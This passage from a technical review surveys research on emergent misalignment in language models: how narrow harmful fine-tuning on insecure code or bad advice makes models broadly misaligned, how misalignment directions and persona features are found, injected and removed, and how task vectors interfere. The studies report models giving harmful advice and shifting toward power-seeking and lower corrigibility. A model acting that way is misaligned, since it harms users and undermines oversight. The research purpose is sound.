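In the paper's natural-language experiments, misalignment rates were higher on prompts that allowed a plausible harmful answer. A model can easily give bad advice about a risky investment, but it is difficult to summarize a passage of mathematics in a way that is both harmful and coherent. A near-zero cell in an interference matrix may therefore be due more to the test prompts than to any separation inside the model.

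### Persona-model collapse

According to the persona account, harmful training moves the Assistant toward a darker character. Costa and Vicente propose that it also damages the model's general ability to play characters, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. They asked models to answer a 30-item moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each character answered every question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

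They calculated two measures:

- **Susceptibility** is how far the characters' average ratings differ, measured as a standard deviation for each question and then averaged over questions. If two characters average 2 and 4 on a question, its standard deviation is 1. If they move to 0 and 5, it is 2.5.
- **Robustness** is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question. If that deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.4, robustness falls from 10 to 2.5.

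Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average across the four model families and lowered robustness by 75%. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. So the characters' answers became both more extreme and less consistent.

Much of the inconsistency came from fine-tuning in general, since training on secure code lowered robustness by 60%. But the inconsistencies were larger after training on insecure code. When repeated answers varied, they differed by two points or more in 49–74% of cases, depending on the model, whereas after training on secure code they usually differed by no more than one point.

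Susceptibility differs more clearly between harmful and benign training. On a personality questionnaire, it rose by 88% in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 1% after fine-tuning on secure code. Bad medical, financial and sports advice raised it by 4–16% in two Qwen models, and several of these increases were small relative to their standard errors. Good medical advice lowered it slightly.

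A loss of general ability is an unlikely cause. None of the four model families scored detectably lower on MMLU after training on insecure code, and GPT-4o answered all 300 simple lookup questions correctly in the same response format. Higher susceptibility means that the characters' average answers moved further apart, which would be surprising if the model could no longer tell the characters apart. A habit of giving extreme answers would also raise susceptibility, even if the model still represented every character distinctly.

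Costa and Vicente therefore recorded Qwen3's activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio at each layer. This ratio can fall if the characters become less varied, but it doesn't change if they all move the same distance in the same direction. Across all layers, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the ratio by only half a percentage point more than fine-tuning on secure code did. At the final layer, the difference was 7 points. This is some evidence that the characters became less distinct, but the effect is concentrated just before the model outputs its next word, and it comes from one training run per condition. Secure code also damaged coherence more in Qwen3 than in the other models.

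## Is there a common internal direction behind emergent misalignment?

Training a model on insecure code, bad medical advice or reward hacking changes many of the same dispositions, perhaps because each kind of training strengthens the same signal inside the model. Researchers have tested this by finding a direction that separates one model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones, then using it to change the behavior of other models.

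### Finding, adding and removing a direction

Researchers usually find a misalignment direction with the method Han and colleagues used for values. They average the residual stream at one layer over a set of misaligned answers and subtract the average over a set of aligned ones. The difference is the misalignment direction, v.

To add the direction, they replace each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To remove it, they scale v to length 1 to get u, then replace h with h − (h · u)u. For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h · u = 2. Subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to u.

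Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular, and −1 if opposite. For two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space, it is typically within about 0.014 of zero.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a direction from a copy of Qwen2.5-14B that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The copy gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. Adding the direction to the original model at a single middle layer made it give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

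In a copy with only nine small adapters, removing one direction at every layer cut misalignment from 11.25% to 1%. The same direction transferred to a model trained on dangerous sports advice with 336 larger adapters, where removing it cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the directions that Soligo and colleagues extracted from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Nadaf measured how far three such models had shifted the residual stream in a common direction and got a score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

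This is good evidence that the medical, financial and sports datasets strengthen a similar signal. But all three consist of bad advice in the same format, so they may have more in common than harmfulness.

A rank-1 adapter, which writes along a single direction, is enough to misalign the model. Puzzlingly, the vector it learned had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer.

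Soligo and colleagues found support for two explanations. The adapter's vector may contain a little of the misalignment direction among much that is irrelevant, since removing that direction from the vector lowered misalignment by 30%. Later layers may also turn the two vectors into similar signals. When the model was steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore have overlapping effects, so a low similarity at one layer is weak evidence that two behaviors are separate.

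The team also looked for separate parts within the nine-adapter model. They classified six adapters as general and two as medical, based on the adapters' activity on different answers. Strengthening the general adapters made 52% of answers misaligned, none of them about medicine. Strengthening the medical adapters made 75% of answers misaligned, but only 7.7% of answers were medically misaligned. Strengthening the medical adapters while reversing the general ones made 30% of answers discuss medicine, so the medical adapters do bring up the topic. But they also produce much general misalignment, so the result falls short of a double dissociation.

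### Do the same components produce the direction?

Different computations could produce similar directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They transplanted the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned copy into the original model, and measured how far this moved the residual stream toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five on this measure for all three copies.

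They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy wrote its answers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Giving one copy the outputs of another copy's heads restored on average 59–119% of the heads' original effect on its preference for misaligned answers, Haseeb and Tahir found. The medical replacement barely changed the preferences of a model trained on good medical advice, so the heads seem to carry something specific to the bad advice.

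These results suggest that the shared direction comes partly from shared components. However, the answer-writing and transfer tests used only nine prompts. The aligned and misaligned texts that defined the directions also all came from the medical model, which could have made the three copies look more alike.

### Persona features and persona vectors

A direction that separates good answers from bad ones has no obvious meaning. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* instead used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers can interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after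 fine-tuning on incorrect advice, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o toward it made the model misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. Changes in its activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the main experiments. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the behavioral test did not yet find any misalignment.

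Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, satire or understatement, and they had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and their sarcastic-fiction feature was more active. The features look more like a family of related characters than a single scale from good to evil. The researchers selected features by their effect on one overall misalignment score, so they could have missed a feature that affected only flattery, for example.

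*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web text that included stories about villains. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. Harmful fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and the Assistant's identity, so it did more than add a bad character.

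Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started from a trait instead of a misaligned model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It generates prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts to get a persona vector. According to Nadaf, these vectors predicted how fine-tuning would shift a trait, and steering with them could strengthen or weaken it.

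Nadaf also lists limitations that Chen and colleagues reported. The vectors mainly tracked how traits differed between types of prompt, and tracked them less well across conversations with the same type of prompt. Negative traits also tended to change together, which could mean that they share a cause or that the vectors do not measure them separately.

### Why training finds the general solution

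A model trained only on bad medical advice could, in principle, learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by the same team as the work on convergent directions, shows that a model can learn this narrow solution when training includes a KL divergence penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities. The narrow solution had its own linear direction.

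The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, achieving a lower loss, and more stable under perturbation. Its direction also had more influence on the model in the pre-training distribution, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning produces it so readily.

Two behaviors can change together because a joint change is easier to learn, even if the model can separate them. Interference shows which solution training tends to reach under particular conditions, and a different training objective could produce a different interference matrix.

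Nadaf also tested whether the general solution has an advantage because the loss is flat along the persona directions in weight space, which would let the disposition drift without making the model worse at anything else. Instead, the loss curved about seven times as sharply along these directions as along matched random ones. However, Nadaf derived the directions from the weight changes of misaligned models and did not check whether harmless fine-tuning would also select sharply curved ones.

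### A persona subspace that exists before harmful training

Researchers who extract a direction from a misaligned model can't tell whether harmful training created it or used something already there. Nadaf therefore extracted a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt. It then read that response twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Since the response was identical both times, any difference in the activations over its tokens had to come from the two descriptions of the writer.

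Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions in each domain. To compare two of these subspaces, one finds the four principal angles between them, θ₁ to θ₄, and averages their squared cosines:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap averaged 0.513 across all pairs of domains, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 45 degrees. Random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average, so the measured overlap was 657 times the level expected by chance.

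Almost any meaningful contrast beats chance in so large a space, so that ratio is weak evidence on its own. Contrasts between topics gave an overlap of 0.455, which is 582 times chance, and contrasts between writing styles gave 0.801. More informatively, the main persona directions had an overlap of only 0.182 with the style directions and 0.097 with the topic directions. So the model represents a reckless writer in a partly similar way across subjects, and style explains only a small part of that representation.

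Nadaf next asked whether fine-tuning is connected to broad misalignment from the start, and calculated how the first optimizer step would change the margin between misaligned and aligned answers.

On 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, the first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code framed as teaching material. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. The first-step effects also correlated at 0.77–0.80 with how far each group's margin moved over the next 375 steps.

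This is weaker support for a persona subspace than it may seem, because the calculation doesn't use the subspace. It mostly predicted how easily any training could shift the answers to a given prompt, and the first step on ordinary chat data was slightly better aligned with the margin than the first step on insecure code. A judge rated 4.5–8.0% of answers as misaligned for the finished models trained on the teaching version, and 1.8–5.2% for those trained on insecure code. The best-known contrast in emergent misalignment therefore did not appear in this model's behavior.

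### Removing and injecting the subspace

The interventions provide stronger evidence. The table compares the two training experiments described earlier with three others. All used a version of the persona subspace that Nadaf had fixed in advance:

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout harmful training | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
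| Remove it from the trained model's activations as it answers | 36% less misalignment | Almost no change with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without removal |
| Keep only the part of the gradient along it | 11.5% misaligned | 26.7% with the full gradient |

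As Nadaf injected the subspace more strongly, misalignment rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. This shows that the subspace is sufficient to produce misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning works the same way, since a signal for a reckless writer might make any model write recklessly.

Removing the subspace during training addresses that question more directly, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice (its score fell from 0.902 to zero). That score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made all the answers well aligned would have lowered it too. Bad medical advice may itself express the reckless persona. The model may also have lost the ability to represent a bad character of any kind, and Nadaf did not test whether it could still play one.

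General damage is a less likely explanation because the treated model's answers became more coherent. The subspace overlapped with a direction for the Assistant character (average cosine similarity 0.565), but misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace perpendicular to that direction.

These experiments used only one 14-billion-weight model, but Nadaf cites a related result by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who removed a persona direction while training models of other sizes. In one experiment, this reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The effect was smaller than in the 14-billion-weight model. The model kept the narrow coding skill, which suggests that removing a persona direction does not always prevent a model from learning the narrow task.

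Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, but the evidence that variety itself spreads misalignment is thin. Training on four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, but a similar mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. When the judge scored actual answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four domains, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this difference was not statistically reliable. A mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%, more than the four-domain mixture.

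### Why weight edits failed

Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition by editing the weights after training. One edit was meant to separate misalignment from the ability to portray a bad author, but it weakened the ability more than the misalignment. Another subtracted the persona component, which made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuned weight change, and this did not selectively reduce misalignment. In the last attempt, Nadaf edited the weights that write to the residual stream so that they could no longer write along the persona subspace. Misalignment returned at the same injection strength as before, and when Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay within the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

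A subspace could matter so much in the activations and so little in the weight updates if fine-tuning changes it indirectly. Suppose an existing layer turns signal a into persona signal p. Fine-tuning can increase p by making an earlier layer produce more a. Blocking updates that write p directly would not prevent this increase, but removing p from the activations would stop its effects. The rank-1 adapter may have worked in a similar way, since its vector differed from the misalignment direction but had partly similar effects in later layers.

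On this reading, the model already has a signal for a reckless writer, and harmful training changes the weights that determine when that signal is active. The resulting disposition depends on the altered weights, the existing layers that turn their output into the signal, and the later layers that respond to it, so it is not stored in any single place.

Weight editing may still be possible despite the failed edits. All three translated the activation subspace into weights in the same way, and the result overlapped with the misalignment direction in weight space about as much as chance would predict. The weight changes in the misaligned models were concentrated in a different set of directions, which Nadaf never edited after training. Blocking those directions during training lowered the misalignment margin by 0.541 units, compared with 0.149 for random directions, but it also greatly reduced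 the model's ability to portray a bad author on request. Nadaf did not measure the overlap between those weight directions and the persona subspace, so the idea that they reflect a single structure is an interpretation.

### Evidence for several directions

The strongest evidence against a universal direction comes from changing the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice. It then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets:

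| Model family | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

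The directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences were very similar, although the two have little in common besides their conversational format. Writing the same medical advice as code reduced the similarity. The averages cover all layers, so the low values are harder to explain by two signals that merge later in the network.

Removing directions gave a similar result. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice was misaligned 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing an insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The insecure-code direction was therefore not responsible for the medical model's misalignment.

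These findings do not rule out a common persona signal. Nadaf's subspace for code overlapped with the one for medicine by 0.479, almost as much as the average pair. Training on either dataset could activate that signal and also change format-related features, and a direction taken from the trained models would mix both effects. Nobody has tested this by running both methods on the same model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also argues that harmful training doesn't give a model a general evil persona. In four models trained on insecure code, harmfulness again fell with distance from the training data (an average rank correlation of −0.75), but models given a system prompt to be evil showed almost no such relationship on average (−0.08). So emergent misalignment differs from playing an evil character, but this doesn't rule out a learned persona, since one learned from narrow data could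 be easier to trigger with familiar prompts.

Other work suggests that emergent misalignment involves a small group of directions rather than a single one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3.5-27B produced more misalignment as the steering vector kept more dimensions, although a low-dimensional subspace contained most of the effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that misalignment arising from well-aligned training data had directions specific to each domain, and concludes that there is no single "evilness" vector.

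Models can also learn a behavior through other directions when training blocks one. Nadaf describes an attempt by Chen and colleagues to penalize movement along a trait's direction during training, which failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from a persona direction during training could increase misalignment, from about 24% to 51% in one experiment. A model may therefore usually produce a behavior through one direction but still be able to use others.

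### How similar are the directions for different traits?

Most of these studies treat misalignment as one thing. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for seven traits from four models before harmful training, using five system prompts that encouraged each trait and five that discouraged it. The traits fell into two groups. One contained honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and the other contained sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence.

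| Model | Average similarity within the first group | Within the second group | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 |

These similarities are far from random but also far from 1, so the traits are related but not interchangeable. Some of the pattern may come from the prompts. For example, one prompt meant to discourage power-seeking described the model as "fully corrigible", which would make the directions for power-seeking and corrigibility less similar regardless of the model's values.

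Nghiem and colleagues then tracked how fine-tuning moved the models along the seven directions. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variation across 48 runs. It corresponded mainly to lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. Correcting for overlap between the traits reduced the figure to 56.9%.

Even this dominant axis reflects more than misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics problems moved the models in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Distance along the axis also did not reliably predict how often a model was misaligned. Two Llama models had moved equally far, but one was misaligned 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

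A detector trained on all seven trait scores missed 1.8% of the checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned. A detector that used only the main axis missed 18.9%, and one that used seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9%. So the trait directions contain information about misalignment that a single axis loses. The seven scores are partly redundant, though, because honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone were enough to reproduce the full detector's decisions. The most informative traits also differed from model to model.

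## What do adding and subtracting weight changes reveal?

For each failed weight edit, Nadaf started with a subspace of activations and looked for its counterpart in the weights. A more direct approach is to start with the weight change that fine-tuning produces. If that change carries a behavior, adding it to the model should strengthen the behavior, and subtracting it should weaken the behavior. Any other effect of adding or subtracting the change is interference.

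### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. If θ is the original weights and τ a task vector, the edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ sets the strength of the edit. If the original weights are (2, 5) and fine-tuning changes them to (2.3, 4.9), the task vector is (0.3, −0.1). Adding it with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it gives (1.7, 5.1). Two vectors can also be added, τ_A + τ_B, to produce one model that does both tasks.

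The experiment closest to a test of values concerned toxic language. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model, and scored 1,000 of its outputs for toxicity. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text to check for general damage.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
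| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The last row shows why the check is necessary, because that model stopped being toxic only by no longer producing language. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size. But perplexity is the only other column in this small interference matrix. The edited model could have become more flattering or more evasive, and perplexity would probably not have shown it.

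Adding task vectors worked well for image classifiers. Models that combined two vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialized models, and the best model that combined eight kept 91.2%. Some of the interference helped; for example, adding the vector for handwritten digits improved a model's accuracy on photographs of house numbers.

### Subtracting opposed fine-tunes

A task vector contains everything that training changed, including changes caused by the topic and format of the data. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) isolates a behavior with contrastive weight steering, which fine-tunes one copy of a model toward the behavior and another toward its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other.

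Suppose both copies learn the same change s from the topic and format, but opposite changes, b and −b, from the behavior. Their task vectors are then s + b and s − b, and subtracting the second from the first cancels s and leaves 2b. For example, (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2). A benign control similarly removes the effect of shared topic and format from an interference matrix.

The shared part cancels only if both copies learn it through the same weights. Any accidental difference between the two datasets also survives, such as the difference in answer length that made earlier experiments on realigning models misleading. If training a model to flatter also makes it hide its mistakes, b will contain both changes. This helps an interference study because the topic and format of the data are less likely to explain a side effect that remains after the subtraction.

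Ilharco and colleagues tested a related use of subtraction called a task analogy. They wanted a model to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without training on labeled Yelp data. They started with the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabeled Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on unlabeled Amazon text. In a medium-sized T5 model, this raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% after training on labeled Yelp reviews. This suggests that subtraction can separate a task from its subject matter to some extent, although there was little room for improvement here.

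### When each vector affects only its own inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give a formal condition for adding vectors without interference, called weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output for input x, and let D_i be the set of inputs that belong to task i. The tasks must have no inputs in common. The model is disentangled if, for every mixture of strengths α in some range,

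f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) for x in D_i

and the output equals that of the original model for inputs outside every task. Each vector then changes the answers to its own inputs and no others, so every off-diagonal cell of the interference matrix is zero.

The disentanglement error measures how far two tasks fall short of this. It compares the merged model's answers with those of each single-vector model on that vector's own inputs, then adds the two rates of disagreement. If the answers differ on 3% of the first task's inputs and 5% of the second's, the error is 0.08. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the error was small near the original weights and rose once the strengths exceeded 1. So two behaviors that look separate under a weak edit can interfere under a strong one.

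The separation comes from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP architecture from random weights on each of eight tasks, and the resulting models averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding all eight weight changes to the random weights produced a model that scored only 5.5%, roughly the same as the untrained network. When they started from pre-trained weights, the combined model scored 71.4%.

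Task arithmetic depends partly on nonlinear effects of the weight changes, so it can't be fully explained by fine-tuning moving the weights so little that outputs change almost linearly with them. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the same vectors to a linear approximation of the model, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. However, the linear approximations were better disentangled, and fine-tuning them from the start produced merged models up to 5.8 points more accurate than those made with ordinary fine-tuning.

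In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask what could produce this separation. In the linear approximation, adding task B's vector does not change task A's answers if τ_B · ∇f(x) = 0 for every input x in task A. This is the same dot product that governs a single training step, but it treats all of fine-tuning as one step. Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the two tasks depend on different features, meaning different columns of the model's weight matrices.

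Separate features are sufficient but not necessary, since the effects of shared weights can also cancel. The theory also predicts that columns serving different tasks will be perpendicular, and in a pre-trained CLIP model the angles between columns cluster tightly around 90 degrees. Random columns of that length would cluster there too, so this is weak evidence for the theory. Liu and colleagues accept that real tasks often share features, so they add a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the columns of the weight update perpendicular. They report that this improves merged models.

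The definition is harder to apply to dispositions because they don't have separate sets of inputs. Pictures of cars are different inputs from pictures of digits, but a request for an opinion on a bad poem tests both a model's honesty and its tendency to flatter. Emergent misalignment violates even the weaker requirement that a vector not change the model's behavior on unrelated inputs.

### Comparing a merge with the sum of its parts

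In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) predict how a merged model would behave if its two vectors acted independently, then measure interference as how far the real model departs from that prediction. They do not divide up the inputs.

The prediction uses logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

ℓ_add = ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ₀

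ℓ₀ comes from the original model, and ℓ_A and ℓ_B come from the models with only vector A or only vector B added. Suppose a token scores 1 in the original model, 3 with vector A and 1.5 with vector B. Vector A adds 2 and vector B adds 0.5, so the predicted score for the merged model is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. If the merged model scores the token 2 instead, the vectors interact.

To compare whole distributions, Zhu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The interaction ratio is

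R = average JSD(merged, predicted) / average JSD(merged, original)

The averages cover 60 prompts and 36 combinations of strengths between 0.2 and 1.2. A ratio of 5% means the prediction's error is a twentieth of the merged model's total change from the original model.

The ratio measures only what the two vectors do together beyond their separate effects, which is narrower than interference. If a safety vector alone makes a model worse at code, that harm is already part of ℓ_B and doesn't count toward R.

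Zhu and colleagues trained adapters for mathematics, code, general instructions and safety on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three random seeds each. They rescaled the vectors to the same length, because a longer vector might interact more only by moving the model further. Their main comparison is between adding a safety vector to a code vector and adding a mathematics vector to the same code vector:

| Test prompts | R for code + mathematics | R for code + safety | Difference in points |
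|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | +6.0 |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | +7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | +2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |

The difference on safety prompts is statistically uncertain. On code and instruction prompts, the difference was also positive (3.0 to 10.6 points) in models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, in Llama-3.1-8B, and after training all the weights instead of an adapter.

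A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that two vectors conflict. Two vectors trained on the same task with different seeds averaged 9.3% on code prompts, the highest value of all, compared with 0.1–0.5% for a code vector combined with a random vector of the same length. Vectors that change the same computation may therefore interact strongly. But adding two near-copies also moves the model twice as far in one direction, so curvature could produce the same result.

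### Predicting pairs in advance

Before training adapters for summarization and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted how strongly each would interact with the existing adapters. They expected high ratios with safety and instructions, medium ratios with code, and low ratios with mathematics. The four pairs in the high group and two in the low group gave eight comparisons between the groups.

All eight comparisons came out as predicted when the ratios were averaged over six sets of prompts. The high pairs ranged from 9.4% to 16.6%, and the low pairs were 6.1% and 8.5%. The comparisons are not independent, because several pairs share an adapter. Shuffling the labels behind the predictions gives only 12 distinct arrangements, and only the real one matched all eight results. The exact p-value is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083, the smallest this design could produce.

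Finer predictions were less accurate. Pairs in the high group exceeded pairs in the middle group in only five of eight comparisons. The high-versus-low predictions were always right on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, but were right only half the time on code prompts and in three of eight cases on mathematics prompts. So the strength of the interaction between two tasks is partly a stable property of the pair, but it isn't visible on some prompts.

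### The same merge under different prompts

Zhu and colleagues then changed only the format of the prompts. On 60 public code problems, the difference between the code-and-safety merge and the code-and-mathematics merge was +6.9 points. It fell to +0.3 when they put the same problems into the instruction template used to train the adapters. In a chat template the adapters had never seen, it was +12.5, although they had predicted that this template would hide the difference too.

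The effect of a weight change depends on the incoming signal, and therefore on the prompt. If a prompt produces little of the signal that a weight change responds to, the change has almost no effect. Two weight changes can interact only on prompts that activate both, so interference depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) traces the collapse under the training template to a further cause, growth in the ratio's denominator. Suppose the interaction is 2 units and the merged model's total departure from the original is 25, so R is 8%. The training template switches on everything the adapters learned, which might raise the departure to 500. The same interaction would then give an R of 0.4%. With two other phrasings of the training format, the denominator grew 11- to 35-fold. A neutral prefix of the same length did not hide the interaction.

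Zhu calculated the interaction at each layer by taking the merged model's activations, subtracting those of the two single-vector models and adding back those of the original model. The layers generated 1.7–1.8 times as much interaction with the template as without it, even though far less of it appeared in the output ratio. The template lowered that ratio when two tasks were merged but raised it when six were. A cell in an interference matrix that reports only a ratio could therefore change sign with the number of tasks merged.

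Finding the interaction at a certain layer is little evidence that it starts there. When Zhu erased the interaction from the activations partway through the network, later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its original size, unless the erasure was close to the output. They could rebuild it because each vector's separate changes were still in place.

In merges that had failed outright, removing the interaction restored none of the lost performance, because the damage came from the vectors' separate effects. The merging method that best preserved behavior also had the highest measured interaction, whereas measures based on the models' internal activations ranked the methods correctly.

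These studies mainly compare probabilities for the first token of a reply. When Zhu and colleagues used whole reference solutions instead, the difference was +3.7 points on code prompts and +1.9 on mathematics, where the first token had shown none. Tests that ran the code the models wrote were inconclusive. Nobody checked whether the models with the safety vector refused harmful requests, so the results concern how weight changes combine and provide little evidence about safety as a disposition.

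### Do angles between vectors predict interference?

Two vectors that point in similar directions might be expected to affect the same behaviors. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually almost perpendicular, with the largest similarities between related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. They suggested that vectors can be added with little interference because they are nearly perpendicular.

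Using angles has some theoretical support. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that under standard assumptions a task vector approximates a gradient. The dot product of two task vectors should then have the same sign as g_A · g_B, and so indicate whether training on A helps or harms B.

In practice, angles have predicted little. Zhu and colleagues could not predict the ratios for unseen pairs from the cosine similarity between vectors, the share of weights on which two vectors disagree in sign, or the overlap between their main directions in each layer. In the 0.5-billion-weight model, vectors for the same task were not detectably more similar than vectors for different tasks, but the code-and-safety difference was as large as in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

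*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with adapters trained on different subjects. The angles between adapters only weakly predicted how well the merged model performed, and a merging method designed around those angles did no better than plain averaging. This is a weak test because the merged models scored only about 0.5% (Llama) and 1.2% (Mistral) on the question set, which left little performance for interference to reduce.

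Angles fail partly because a single number averages over all inputs, while the effect of a weight change depends on the prompt. Adam and curvature also weaken the link between task vectors and gradients. Two perpendicular changes in early layers can become similar signals in later layers, as happened with the adapter that caused emergent misalignment.

### Is there a separate safety region?

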